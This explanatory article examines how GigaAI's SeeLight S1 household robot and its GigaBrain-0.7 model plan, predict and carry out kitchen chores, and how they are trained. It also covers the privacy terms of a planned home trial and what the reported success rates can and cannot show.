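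In a July interview, Ye Yun told 房 and colleagues that the company's algorithms had three layers: world simulation, action alignment and reinforcement through experience. Ye and colleagues divide GigaBrain-0.7 into the same three layers, which suggests that at least the outline of the new design existed by early summer. The first model in the series, GigaBrain-0, dates from October 2025, so the S1's software in June probably resembled one of these two designs or something in between.

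### Mapping the flat

The S1 navigates with a three-dimensional map it makes when it first enters a home. After someone rearranges the rooms, the user says "relearn the environment" and the robot updates the map within minutes. 武 says no engineer has to visit.

The map matters most at the start of a chore, because a robot in the living room cannot see the microwave it has to reach. A three-dimensional scan records only surfaces, so the software also has to label them, for instance by marking one box as the microwave and one flat surface as the dining table. 武 mentions furniture but not appliances, so it is unclear whether the microwave is on the map or the robot finds it by looking along the counter.

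GigaAI has not explained how the map connects to GigaBrain. In the GigaBrain-0.7 paper, the model receives camera images, the instruction, the state of the robot's joints and a code for the type of robot, but no map. The training data include the speed of the wheeled base, so the model could learn to drive a short way towards something in view. A separate navigation program probably takes the robot from room to room.

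Fourier's staff told 胡 that the GR-3, the humanoid that fetched an apple in Shanghai, uses a similar arrangement. Its software links a large language model to a 3D memory of objects and rooms, a route planner and a movement controller. The memory also records what each room is for, which would help with an order like "put this in the kitchen".

The spoken update depends on the user noticing that the map is out of date. Someone who moves the microwave will probably remember to tell the robot, but few people would mention leaving a clothes horse in the hallway.

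### From speech to text

Ye Yun told Chen and Liu that the S1 can carry out commands in everyday spoken language, but GigaAI has not described how the robot recognizes speech. GigaBrain appears to work only with text. In Hugging Face's *GigaBrain-0.7 · 3.5B vision-language-action model*, a web demonstration of the released model, the user supplies three camera views, an instruction and the robot's joint angles, but no sound. The S1 must therefore have a separate program that turns speech into text before any planning starts, and that program could come from another company.

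The text may then need rewording. GigaBrain-0.7's training instructions came from many collections, some in Chinese, that used different names for the same gripper. Ye and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the instructions in a standard form and matched the Chinese ones to the English ones. A model trained this way would probably respond best to a short, standard command. The reporter's order was in conversational Chinese, so the S1's software may have translated or simplified it first.

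At the Shanghai exhibition in July, 胡 noticed that some robots of this kind failed to respond promptly to voice commands because the hall was loud. The Wuhan flat was presumably much quieter, but a family kitchen with the extractor fan and television on might not be.

The robot may also plan and move well but serve the wrong meal because the software misidentified the name of the food. Repeating the order aloud before starting could catch this error, although neither account of the visit mentions the robot doing so.

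### GigaBrain-0: a subgoal in words and ten points on the image

*GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier design, a model for two-armed robots on wheels. The model takes the instruction and camera images, which can include depth (the distance to each point in the picture). It produces an intermediate plan, which the paper calls an "embodied chain of thought". The name comes from a technique in which language models write out their reasoning before they answer.

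A person could read two parts of this plan. One is a short phrase naming the next subgoal, such as "open microwave". The other is a sketch of the gripper's path, drawn as ten evenly spaced points on the camera image. For the microwave, the points might run from the gripper's current position to the door handle, then along the curve the handle follows as the door opens. The plan also contains a coded version of the movement, mainly to speed up training.

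The model writes the subgoal one piece of a word at a time, as a chatbot does, but calculates all ten points at once to save time. During training, software compares those points with the path the gripper took in a recorded demonstration. The penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of points, so one large error increases it more than several small ones. Because the image is flat, the points can guide the gripper to the microwave's opening but don't specify how far in it should go. The model has to get that distance from the depth data when it generates the movement.

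The subgoal phrases depend on how the engineers labelled the training recordings. Existing vision-language models were poor at dividing a long chore into steps, and doing it by hand took too long. Ye, Wang and colleagues therefore split each recording wherever the gripper opened or closed. A vision-language model then labelled each piece with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "pick [object]" or "open [device]".

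This method suits picking things up and putting them down, because the gripper closes at the start and opens at the end. It is less suited to using a microwave, because a robot can press the start button without opening or closing its gripper and doesn't need to move the gripper while the food heats. The method would probably merge both steps with the ones before or after them, so a model trained only on these labels might never learn to name "wait for the heating to finish" as a step.

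GigaBrain-0 also could not predict the result of a step while the robot was working. GigaAI used its world model only to produce extra training material, for example by changing the colours and lighting in recorded videos. In GigaBrain-0.5M*, a version from February 2026, the company added predictions of future images and of progress, which it developed further in GigaBrain-0.7.

### How GigaBrain-0.7 chooses the next step

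GigaBrain-0.7 divides the work among three neural networks, which GigaAI calls systems. System 2 plans, System 3 predicts and evaluates, and System 1 generates the movements.

System 2 is a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. It receives the user's request and the current camera image, describes the relevant objects and where they are, and then outputs one step. In the paper's example, the request is "hang the item on the hanger". System 2 describes the hats and bags in view and outputs the step "pick up the red hat".

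System 2 outputs only the step to do now. Later it receives a new image and outputs another step, so the order comes from a series of separate decisions. The paper does not describe the robot making a complete list at the start. Using a new image for each decision helps when things move, but if System 2 misreads one, it may send the robot back to a step it has already finished.

The training recordings have labels for the whole task and for the step in progress at each moment. In part of the training, the model receives both labels and only has to predict the movement. In the rest, it receives only the task label and must infer the current step before predicting the movement, much as the S1 must when someone asks for hot chicken wings.

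The labels no longer depend on the gripper. Another AI model divided the videos into steps, and people corrected the unclear cases. Ye and colleagues also produced questions and answers about the recorded scenes, including the task's current stage, the next step, the result of an action and whether the task was complete. With this labeling method, "wait for the heating to finish" could at least appear as a step.

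Some researchers doubt that a model built around language is the right basis for a robot. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told 房 and colleagues that such models do not efficiently represent three-dimensional space, physical cause and effect, or movement. For example, the step "pick up the red hat" leaves out where the hat is, how soft it is and what lies on top of it. GigaBrain-0.7 partly makes up for this by giving System 1 the camera images and a predicted picture along with the words.

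### Telling apart moments that look alike

A single image often does not show how far a chore has progressed. A gripper just above a plate looks much the same whether it is about to pick the plate up or has just put it down. A robot that uses only the latest image may keep picking up and putting down the same plate indefinitely.

GigaBrain-0.7 has a short-term visual memory in the part of the network that processes images. For each region of the picture, the network first combines information from the last few frames. It then relates the regions of the current frame to one another and discards the old frames. The resulting image includes some information about what just happened but takes up about as much space in the model as an ordinary image, so the memory adds little computation in the rest of the network. During training, the engineers randomly left out past frames so that the model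 would not depend on having a fixed number of them.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with one example. The version of the model without memory kept returning to the same position and repeating the same action, while the version with memory left the loop and went on with the task. The example comes with no success rates, so it doesn't show how often memory helps.

The short-term memory may also not help with planning. According to the paper's introduction, System 2, the network that chooses the next step, uses both current and past images to track progress. In the detailed description of the design, however, System 2 receives only the current image, and the short-term memory is an input to System 1, the network that moves the arms. If the detailed description is right, System 2 chooses the next step without a record of the last few moments.

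### How System 3 predicts and scores progress

System 3 is a world model with about 5 billion parameters. It receives the current image, the state of the robot's joints and the step from System 2, and generates a short video of what should happen next. System 1 receives the last frame as a picture of the intended result. For "open the microwave door", that frame might show the door wide open with the gripper still on the handle.

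The paper is inconsistent about how far ahead the video extends. In some passages it covers the whole step, and in another only one action chunk. In the Hugging Face demonstration, a chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds, so a picture from the end of one might show the gripper only slightly closer to the handle. Ye and colleagues report that looking further ahead than one chunk improved results on complex tasks, which suggests their best version used the longer video.

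System 3 also estimates how far the robot has got with the current step. The software turns two of these estimates into a simple yes or no:

A = 1 if V(t+δ) − V(t) > 0, and A = 0 otherwise.

Here, V(t) is the estimated progress towards finishing the step at time t. δ is a short interval within one action chunk, so it would be at most about 1.7 seconds on the robot in the demonstration. V(t+δ) is the estimated progress at the end of that interval. The label A is 1 if progress increased and 0 if it stayed the same or fell.

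Suppose the robot is pulling the microwave door and V rises from 0.40 to 0.46. The difference is 0.06, so A is 1. If the gripper instead slips off the handle and V falls from 0.40 to 0.31, the difference is −0.09 and A is 0. The size of the change doesn't affect A, so a tiny improvement gets the same label as a large one.

GigaAI uses these labels mainly in post-training, the extra training on demonstrations of a particular task. System 1 receives each recorded movement with its label and learns which movements tend to go with progress. When the robot is working, the software sets A to 1. This is like training a writer on essays marked good or bad and then asking for a good one. The robot does not generate several possible movements, score them and choose the best.

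The score is therefore a weaker safeguard during a chore than it might seem. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drops the lid of a box. System 3's estimate falls sharply and rises again once the robot recovers the lid, so the network can detect a failure. But Ye and colleagues do not describe a way for a falling score to stop the robot or make System 2 choose a different step.

System 1 can also work without these signals, which would be useful on a household robot whose computer was too slow to run the world model. In post-training, the engineers withheld the predicted picture half the time and the progress label 15% of the time, independently of each other, so System 1 had neither in 7.5% of cases. The two signals raised success rates in GigaAI's tests, but System 1 learns to use them only in post-training, so they are of little help with a chore the robot has not been post-trained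 on.

### Bread and wings, step by step

The table below shows how a system like GigaBrain-0.7 could turn the reporter's order into steps. The steps are illustrative, because GigaAI has not published the ones that the robot's software chose on 5 June. The table assumes that the wings were on a dish and that the robot did one job after the other.

| Step that System 2 might name | What the camera images should show first |
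|---|---|
| Pick up the bread | Bread within reach and an empty gripper |
| Put the bread on the dining table | Bread in the gripper and a clear space on the table |
| Pick up the dish of wings | Bread on the table, wings within reach and an empty gripper |
| Open the microwave door | A closed door, and one gripper free while the other holds the dish |
| Put the dish in the microwave | A wide-open door and enough room inside |
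| Close the door | The whole dish inside and both grippers clear of the door |
| Set the time and start the microwave | No gap around the door |
| Wait | A lit window or a countdown on the display |
| Open the door again | A dark window or an "end" message |
| Take out the dish | An open door and the dish in view |
| Put the dish on the dining table | The dish level in the gripper and a clear space on the table |

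The hardest decision comes when the robot faces a closed microwave with the wings inside. It should press start if they have not been heated and open the door if they have, but the door, the counter and the robot's empty grippers look the same just before heating and just after, and the dish is hidden behind dark glass. If the robot guesses wrong, it will either serve the wings cold or heat them twice.

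If the microwave had been running for two minutes, a memory of the last few frames would not settle the question, because they would all show the same closed door. The paper does not give the length of the memory, but "short-term" suggests seconds. The display could help if the cameras can read it. Many microwaves also beep, but a model without a sound input would need another program to detect the beep. The simplest solution would be a timer and a written record of finished steps, kept outside the neural networks. GigaAI may well have something like this, because 武 lists timing among the steps of heating food.

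Other companies have had the same difficulty. Spirit AI, which makes the Moz1 robot that 胡 watched tidying a living room, announced that the latest version of its model had overcome its "goldfish memory". The company says the robot keeps track of where objects are and how much of the task is done.

Waiting is also hard to learn from the training data. Ye and colleagues cut out long stretches in which the robot did not move, because most of them taught the model nothing useful. A robot waiting in front of a microwave produces such a stretch. The progress estimate may also stay flat during the wait, in which case the label would be 0 and the model would learn to treat waiting as a failure to make progress. A model trained this way might open the door too early. A timer that held the robot still would prevent this.

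Fetching the bread while the wings heat would use the time better, but it would rely more on memory. System 2 would have to output "pick up the bread" while the microwave was running and later return to the wings, which would not be visible in its view of the dining table. The original request would help because it mentions the wings, but System 2 would still have to infer from the missing dish that this half of the job was unfinished.

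Suppose the robot tips the dish on its way to the microwave and a wing falls onto the counter. The next image shows the wing beside the dish, so System 2's output should mention it and give a new step, "pick up the wing". System 1 then has to put down the dish, grasp the small, greasy wing and put it back with the others. It will do this well only if its training included similar recoveries.

If the wing lands on the floor behind the robot's base, the cameras may miss it, and the robot would serve one wing fewer. If the robot detects the wing, putting it back on the dish would bring the scene closer to the expected picture and might well count as progress. A person would throw the wing away, but the reporter's order did not include that rule, so the robot would need to have learned it elsewhere.

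### What "no script" means

Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the S1 follows no pre-written script, but how much that means depends on what counts as a script.

In the strictest sense, a script is a fixed sequence of motions that the robot repeats the same way every time, like a welding arm in a car factory. If someone moved the bread ten centimetres to the left, the gripper would miss it. Fourier's staff described traditional robots in similar terms, telling 胡 that they depend on preset routes and fixed commands.

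A robot with a learned routine would find the bread in its new place, because it adjusts its movements to what the cameras show, but it would still follow the order of steps in its demonstrations. GigaBrain-0 cleared a table this way after training on 100 demonstrations. The robot separated the bowls from the plates, put the plates in a bin and then added the bowls. GigaAI could fairly say that there was no script, because nobody had to program that order, but the robot had probably copied it from people.

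Making a new plan is harder. The robot has to combine steps it knows in a requested order that no demonstration contained. For example, a user might ask it to put the wings in the microwave, fetch the bread and only then start the heating.

The S1 practised in that flat and went through many rounds of training for each step of heating food, which suggests that it uses learned routines. That fits Zhu's remark about scripts, because a learned routine is not a fixed sequence of motions. But Zhu also made the stronger claim that the robot can plan the steps a request needs, which a robot repeating a learned routine does not have to do.

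The two-part request can show that the robot picks out the right objects from a sentence and does two familiar chores in the order given, but not that it made a new plan. A simple program could match "get me some bread" to a fetching routine and "heat the chicken wings" to a heating routine, then run one after the other. Even a fixed sequence of motions could have produced the same meal if staff had put the food in marked positions, although Ye's statement that the robot copes with disruption makes this unlikely.

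GigaAI has some evidence that the Maker H01 can handle new combinations. In one short demonstration, the robot followed an instruction to move grapes, although its H01 training data contained neither grapes nor that scene or combination of actions. On three longer unfamiliar tasks, including heating food in a microwave, the H01 succeeded in an average of only 13.3% of attempts without post-training. Poor planning may not have caused the failures, since a robot can plan correctly and still make a physical mistake, such as dropping the dish.

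A visitor could test the S1 by varying the reporter's breakfast order. Choosing which of the two foods to heat and which to ask for first gives four versions. If the robot had one stored routine for the whole breakfast, it would get only one version right. Success at all four would show that it can recombine its chores, though each chore could still be a learned routine.

To test whether the robot makes a new plan within a chore, the visitor could ask it to put the wings in the microwave and close the door without pressing start. In demonstrations of heating food, someone almost always presses start after closing the door, so a robot following a learned routine would tend to do the same.

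## How the robot learns and carries out each step

When System 2, the planning part of GigaBrain-0.7, outputs a step such as "open the microwave door", System 1 turns it into movements of the arms and wheels. System 1 combines two neural networks. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters processes the camera images and the text. An action network with 0.5 billion parameters uses the results to calculate an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.

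### How the two networks work together

Both networks process their input in a series of layers, and the action network uses the vision-language model's intermediate results at every layer. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler design that passed on only the last layer's results. It was three times as fast, but it succeeded in 40% of fruit-picking attempts and no shirt-folding attempts, compared with 88% and 30% for the full design. Perhaps the last layer had lost details that the arms need, such as the exact edge of a sleeve. A system more than twice the size, with a larger vision-language model, picked fruit slightly more often but also failed at every shirt. GigaAI usually ran only 10 to 20 trials per task, so the 30% may represent as few as three shirts.

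When System 1 outputs a wrong movement in training, the software adjusts the networks' parameters to reduce the error. Unrestricted adjustments could gradually erase what the larger network, the vision-language model, has already learned about words and objects. GigaAI therefore applies them at full strength to the action network and at reduced strength to the vision-language model.

The same action network controls many types of robot, but each type has its own small input and output layers, because robots differ in their joints and controls. If the SeeLight S1's body differs from the Maker H01's, the S1 needs its own layers and some recordings to train them.

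### Turning random numbers into a movement

The simplest way to train the action network, penalising it for every difference from a demonstration, works badly when there are several good ways to move. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and the bread, and half the demonstrators reached 5 centimetres to the left of it and half 5 centimetres to the right. The output with the smallest average squared error is halfway between, which sends the gripper into the cup.

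System 1 avoids this with a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers and gradually shifts them until they form a movement like those in the demonstrations. In the cup example, some random starts end on the left and others on the right.

For training, the software takes a demonstrated movement, a, and a random number, ε, and mixes them:

a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The raised τ is a label, not a power. The value of τ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the proportions of the mixture, which is pure noise at 0 and the demonstrated movement at 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ, the camera images and the instruction. It has to output the velocity that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

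target = a − ε

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 10 centimetres forward, so a = 10, and the random number is ε = −2. The target is 10 − (−2) = 12. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, so the network receives 1 and should output 12. If it outputs 11, the penalty is (12 − 11)² = 1.

Starting at −2 and moving at a velocity of 12 for one unit of time gives −2 + 12 × 1 = 10, the demonstrated movement. This "time" only marks a stage in the calculation, which finishes before the arm makes the movement.

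In the flat, there is no demonstration to aim for, so the software starts with a random number. The network estimates the velocity from the images and the instruction, the software moves the number a short way, and these two steps repeat. With ten equal updates and perfect estimates, each update would add 1.2 centimetres. The actual estimates change between updates because, at the start, many demonstrations could have produced the same mixture. As τ approaches 1, fewer demonstrations could have produced the mixture, and the result settles on one way of moving.

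GigaBrain-0 and GigaBrain-0.5 give the target with the opposite sign, ε − a. This also works if the software subtracts the velocity instead of adding it.

A real chunk contains far more than one number. If it covered 50 moments and the robot had 16 motors, the network would shift 800 numbers together. Calculating them together helps the arms coordinate, for instance when one gripper holds the dish while the other pulls the door.

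### Why the robot moves in chunks

System 1 takes 0.221 seconds to calculate a chunk, which contains many commands. A robot that needed 30 commands a second would need one every 0.033 seconds, so it would move in jerks if it had to wait for a separate calculation each time. System 1 could calculate seven more chunks in the 1.7 seconds that a chunk lasts in Hugging Face's demonstration.

The robot can carry out the beginning of a chunk, then take new images and recalculate the rest. If the gripper slips off the microwave handle half a second into a 1.7-second chunk, a robot that finishes the chunk will pull at the air for another 1.2 seconds, while one that recalculates sooner can reach for the handle again. GigaAI has not published how much of each chunk the S1 carries out before it recalculates.

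Even when it recalculates often, the robot acts on slightly old images. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels more than 4 centimetres in 0.221 seconds. The delay is harmless if the bread is lying still, but a child's hand can enter the gripper's path in that time. The sensors that stop the robot on contact should therefore work independently of System 1.

The calculation time probably accounts for little of the robot's slowness in Wuhan. Even if the S1 had stood still for 0.221 seconds before every 1.7-second chunk, its movements would have taken only 13% longer. Cautious arm speeds, driving and repeated grasps are more likely reasons for the estimated 19 to 40 seconds per step.

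However, Ye and colleagues do not name the computer that took 0.221 seconds, and a household robot may carry a slower one. Planning and prediction also take time. The world model in an earlier GigaBrain model took 0.25 seconds per prediction on an A800, a data-centre processor. GigaAI developed a smaller version of GigaBrain-0 for the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer compact enough to fit inside a robot, but has not announced which computer the S1 uses.

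### What is in the training data

Before GigaBrain-0.7 practises any particular chore, it learns from 37,257 hours of recorded or generated movement.

| Source | Hours | Share | How GigaAI obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 20,536 | 55.1% | Its own robots and outside collections |
| Hand-held grippers | 8,252 | 22.1% | People do tasks with a gripper that records its position and opening |
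| First-person video | 2,862 | 7.7% | Cameras film people's hands from the wearer's viewpoint |
| Simulation | 1,454 | 3.9% | Virtual robots move in a physics program |
| Generated video | 4,153 | 11.1% | A world model alters real recordings |

The training also includes 272 million examples that pair images with captions or questions and answers, to preserve the vision-language model's general knowledge.

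The Maker H01 supplies 43.8% of the real-robot frames, or about 9,000 hours if its frame rate was typical. Its recordings average about 1,050 frames, or 37 seconds at the collection's average frame rate. That is long enough for a step or two, so few recordings can show a whole chore as long as the eight-minute breakfast run.

GigaAI also converted the hand-held recordings to fit the H01's arms. Its software checked that the robot could reach each position, and engineers replayed a sample of the recordings on a real H01. Including the converted recordings, about 46% of all the hours of data fit the H01. These hours are more useful for the S1 if its arms are similar to the H01's.

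Hand-held grippers are cheaper than robots and capture a close view of the object, but they don't record a robot's joint movements. First-person video doesn't either, and it has no gripper, but it shows a wider range of objects and rooms. To test whether such recordings help, Ye and colleagues started with 3,000 hours of robot data and added equal amounts of gripper recordings or first-person video. Each improved the robot's performance, and the two together improved it most. The benefit remained after the robot had trained on specific tasks.

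More robot data also improved fruit handling gradually, but folding crumpled clothes depended much more sharply on the amount of data, because a shirt can lie in countless shapes and the robot needs to have encountered something like each of them.

GigaAI trained GigaBrain-0.5, described in February 2026, on about 4,000 hours of data from real robots and more than 6,000 hours of generated data. By August, the real-robot hours had increased fivefold, and generated data had fallen from about 60% of the total to 11%. Generated video can easily change the colour of a kitchen, but it starts from movements already recorded. For GigaBrain-0, the world model made about ten versions of each clip, all with the same robot actions.

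Fang and colleagues report that Chen Yihao's centre in Zhejiang plans to record 600,000 hours of data in 2026. That is about 16 times GigaBrain-0.7's total. People there wear light, flexible sensors while they do housework, and software converts their movements and touch data into examples for robots.

### Recording demonstrations in Wuhan

The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, GigaAI's partner on the S1, is a large recording site in Wuhan. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that it has mock kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. In one area, trainers wear virtual-reality headsets and a virtual hand copies their movements, for example when they pick up a rose and put it in a vase. Staff member Hu Longdan told Xinhua that robots learn the hand movements of housework through this kind of remote control.

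By November, the centre's 40 trainers, mostly in their early twenties, were producing more than 20,000 usable recordings a day, according to 光明网's *人工智能训练师“解锁”具身智能产业新图景* (2026). That is about 500 per trainer, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day.

GigaAI probably recorded some of its early data at the centre. Ye, Wang and colleagues report that the company recorded 1,182 hours of data for GigaBrain-0 in a 3,100-square-metre area with industrial, commercial, office, residential and laboratory settings. The centre has the same five categories in just over 3,000 square metres. If they are the same place, the "private residences" and "apartment interiors" in the paper may be mock rooms, which have real furniture and appliances but vary less than the same number of families' homes.

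### From demonstrations to the robot's own attempts

Broad training gives the model a general ability to grasp, carry and open things. Post-training then teaches it a particular task, using demonstrations from the robot that will do it. For GigaBrain-0.7, engineers adjust Systems 1 and 2 at this stage and leave System 3, the world model, unchanged.

Demonstrations by skilled operators seldom show how to recover from mistakes, and recording more of them may not fix this. An operator usually grasps the microwave handle correctly, so the robot has few examples of what to do when its gripper stops 2 centimetres short. The robot will sometimes make that mistake, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. Small errors can therefore build up until the task fails.

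GigaAI had a method for dealing with this before the S1 entered the flat. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which engineers first train a world model to predict future images and how close the task is to completion. The robot model learns to use those predictions. Then the robot attempts the task while a person stands ready to take over, and the engineers retrain both models on the results before the robot tries again.

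The robot's own attempts are useful partly because they contain movements it already tends to make, while a remote operator may move in a rhythm that is hard for the model to reproduce. When a person takes over from the robot, the recording can contain a jerk or a break. GigaAI's software detects and removes these transitions because the robot might otherwise learn to imitate them.

GigaBrain-0.5M* also scores progress in a way that penalises delay. The robot loses one point for each moment the task continues and many points if it fails, so the estimated value of a situation is roughly minus the number of moments still needed. Suppose the estimate is −100 when the robot starts to pull the microwave door and −85 ten moments later. Ignoring the small discount that the method applies to later points, the score for those ten moments is:

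−10 + (−85) − (−100) = 5

The robot spent ten moments and cut the expected number remaining by 15, so it did better than expected. If the estimate had reached only −95, the score would be −5, and the software would label the movement poor even though the door had opened a little. GigaBrain-0.7's progress label is more lenient and counts any increase as good, so a slow pull on the door would pass. Robots in GigaAI's tests still folded clothes faster with the label than without it.

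In GigaBrain-0.7, two further stages follow post-training. In the first, which is offline, the model learns from attempts the robot has already made. Engineers collect successes, failures and human corrections, and the software compares how well each part of an attempt went with how well it was predicted to go. Parts that went better than predicted get more weight in training, and the rest get less. A failed attempt can therefore still be useful. If the robot opens the microwave neatly and then drops the dish, the software can give more weight to the opening than to the drop.

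The robot then goes back to work for the online stage, and training continues with data from its new attempts. When it gets stuck, an operator takes control and demonstrates how to recover. If the dish catches on the edge of the microwave, for example, the operator might lift it slightly and slide it in. The recording starts from the position where the robot got stuck, so it supplies an example that the original demonstrations lacked. A second network, called a critic, estimates how well the task is going, and the software uses that estimate and the final outcome to adjust System 1.

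Success rates rose at both stages on all four tasks that GigaAI tested, but none of them was a kitchen chore. The H01 did only one of the tasks, fitting a bearing to a workpiece, while other robots packed a gift box, installed a link and tightened a cable tie. GigaAI has left the details of its correction procedure for a later paper, so it is unknown how much human work the improvement took. The amount of work would largely determine whether the method is practical for a new chore in a new home.

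### A thousand rounds in the same flat

武 reports more than a thousand rounds of training for each step of heating food but does not define a round. It could be a demonstration by remote control, an attempt by the robot or a run in simulation. Shen and Du report less than a month of on-site training.

The two figures are compatible. If heating food has twelve steps and each round takes 30 seconds, a thousand rounds of every step take 100 hours. Two robots working eight hours a day would need just over six days, or perhaps two weeks if putting the food back and closing the microwave between rounds took the team as long as the rounds themselves.

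Seven chores of the same length would take those two robots about 44 days, not counting time for resetting. The team therefore probably had more robots, did some of the training elsewhere or counted chores with fewer steps. The official test in the complex began only on 31 May, so the on-site training either started before then or had lasted less than a week when the reporter visited.

So many repetitions in one place would be wasteful for general training. When Ye, Wang and colleagues prepared data for GigaBrain-0, they removed near-identical demonstrations and kept no more than 50 varied ones for each task. They also complained that most robot projects keep recording in the same few scenes.

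Near-identical repetitions are useful, however, for a demonstration in one flat. The robot learns from them how hard to pull that flat's microwave door, where to stop its base and how the bread looks under the lights there. It also learns from rounds that go slightly wrong how to recover from mistakes that are common in that kitchen.

Some of this would help in another home, since a robot that has learned to keep a dish level can do so in any kitchen. But training reinforces whatever predicts the right movement, including coincidences. If the microwave handle was always on the right and a little below the wall socket, the network may have learned to reach for that position instead of recognising a handle. This shortcut would work in the practice flat, so the mistake would appear only in a kitchen where the microwave door opens the other way.

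Ye and colleagues report results from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots. Models practised 50 tasks in tidy scenes, with 50 demonstrations of each. X-VLA, a model from outside GigaAI, succeeded in 68% of attempts in tidy scenes but only 21% when the software randomly altered the surroundings. GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded in 67% of attempts in tidy scenes and 68% in altered ones. This suggests that a robot can practise in uniform scenes and still work in varied ones if its earlier training was broad enough.

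But that test kept the tasks the same and mostly changed how the scene looked. In GigaAI's tests with real robots, performance dropped when objects, layouts or instructions were unfamiliar. Ye and colleagues found that the hardest cases were those in which the object, the scene and the combination of actions all changed. Moving the robot to a stranger's home would often change all three.

A month of on-site training per home would be impractical, because one team would need more than eight years to cover the 100 households in the planned trial. Ye Yun told 房 and colleagues that one type of GigaAI model, which predicts the scene and the robot's actions together, needed about a tenth of the usual data to reach the same ability. If that applied to practice in a new flat, learning to heat food might take 100 rounds per step, or ten hours in total. Nobody has published a test of this with an S1.

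### What family homes would add, and on what terms

Ordinary homes could supply the variety that the Wuhan flat lacks. One hundred robots each doing an hour of chores a day would record 36,500 hours in a year, almost as much as GigaBrain-0.7's entire movement dataset. Xu Huazhe of Tsinghua University, who founded a robotics company, told 房 and colleagues that data from homes is better than repetitive factory recordings for developing general abilities because homes are disorderly.

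Some of the hours would be more useful than others. A robot that wipes the same table every evening soon produces nearly identical data, and a failed attempt does not include the correct movement unless someone demonstrates it. In the training method for GigaBrain-0.7, an operator demonstrates the movement when the robot gets stuck. In a family's kitchen, the operator would have to be in the room or watch through the robot's cameras.

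GigaAI's plan to put robots in furniture malls is a partial alternative to collecting data in homes. In a company text on 中华网, GigaAI says malls have particular advantages in the diversity and security of data. Their showrooms contain many kinds of sofa and kitchen and have no residents, but they lack most of the mess that robots can learn from in real homes.

Ye Yun set out the basic terms of the household trial in a China Daily article that People's Daily Online reprinted. If users give informed consent, the company will record data while the robot works. It will use the data only for product research and optimisation, including checking functions and finding faults. Full details of the trial had not come out by then.

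Ye did not say whether the company would also collect the robot's map of the home, how long it would keep recordings, whether staff could watch live, or how consent would work for children and visitors.

"Product research" presumably includes training later versions of GigaBrain. GigaAI has released GigaBrain-0.7 for anyone to download, so a future public model could contain skills learned from a family's recordings, though not the recordings themselves. If the family withdrew consent, GigaAI could delete the videos, but removing their influence from a trained model would be much harder.

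Chen Yingying of the Chinese Academy of Sciences recommends that household robots process all data on board, without an internet connection, so that the data never leave the home. That would protect the family's privacy, but GigaAI could not then use the recordings to improve its other robots. A family could reasonably want to choose whether to share recordings, and to have the robot still do its chores if they refuse.

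## Success rates measured on similar chores

GigaAI has not published a success rate for the SeeLight S1 at any chore, but its tests of the Maker H01 include two kitchen chores similar to those in Wuhan. Ye and colleagues reported in August that an H01 running GigaBrain-0.7, trained separately for each chore, completed "food preparation and heating" in 85% of attempts and "dish cleanup and washing" in 100%.

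### How GigaAI ran the tests

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. Most tasks had 10 to 20 attempts. Before the tests, the engineers post-trained every model, including those from other companies, on demonstrations of the task recorded on the same type of robot.

The percentages give a better idea of how many attempts there were. With ten attempts, every score would be a multiple of 10%, so the 85% for heating food requires at least 20 attempts, such as 17 successes in 20. Scores of 20.8% and 79.2% on other tasks fit 5 and 19 successes in 24. The scores for arranging tableware, 45.6% and 75.6%, fit 41 and 68 successes in 90. Ninety full attempts would be far more than usual, so GigaAI may have counted single pieces of tableware or averaged several versions of the task. If it counted pieces, the H01's success rate for laying the whole table was lower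 than its score.

Ye and colleagues do not list the steps of the two kitchen chores. "Food preparation and heating" could start with a dish on the counter or with a closed refrigerator, and "washing" could mean loading a dishwasher or rinsing plates at a sink. The published rules include no time limit and nothing about human help. Ye and colleagues also report no completion times for these chores, so an H01 that took twenty minutes to heat a meal could have the same 85% success rate as one that took five.

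### Results after training for each chore

The main competitor in the tests was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence. GigaAI also tested GigaBrain-0.1, an earlier model of its own.

| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | π0.5 | GigaBrain-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish cleanup and washing | 100.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Household item storage | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
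| Food preparation and heating | 85.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Play-dough kneading | 79.2% | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Tableware arranging | 75.6% | 51.1% | 45.6% |
| Rice sweeping | 45.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cube sorting | 41.7% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Average | 74.1% | 45.2% | 43.2% |

The H01 did better at washing up than at sorting cubes, even though a small child can sort cubes. One likely reason is that sorting repeats the same grasp and placement many times, and a single misplaced cube makes the attempt fail. If the robot had a 90% chance of placing each of eight cubes correctly, it would sort them all only 43% of the time. Sweeping rice is similar, since the attempt may fail if a few grains are left behind.

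### How much twenty attempts can show

Seventeen successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 85%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. A robot with a true success rate of 64% would succeed 17 or more times in 20 about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would succeed 17 or fewer times about 8% of the time. For a family that heats one meal a day, a 64% success rate means a failure every three days on average, and a 95% rate means one every three weeks.

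GigaAI would need roughly 200 attempts to narrow the range to about five percentage points either side of 85%. At eight minutes each, they would take about 27 hours of robot time, plus the time someone needs to put the food back and close the microwave between attempts.

The perfect score for washing up may also come from very few attempts. π0.5 scored 40% and GigaBrain-0.1 scored 50%, both multiples of 10%, so each model may have been tested only ten times. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and 20 in 20 with a rate as low as 84%.

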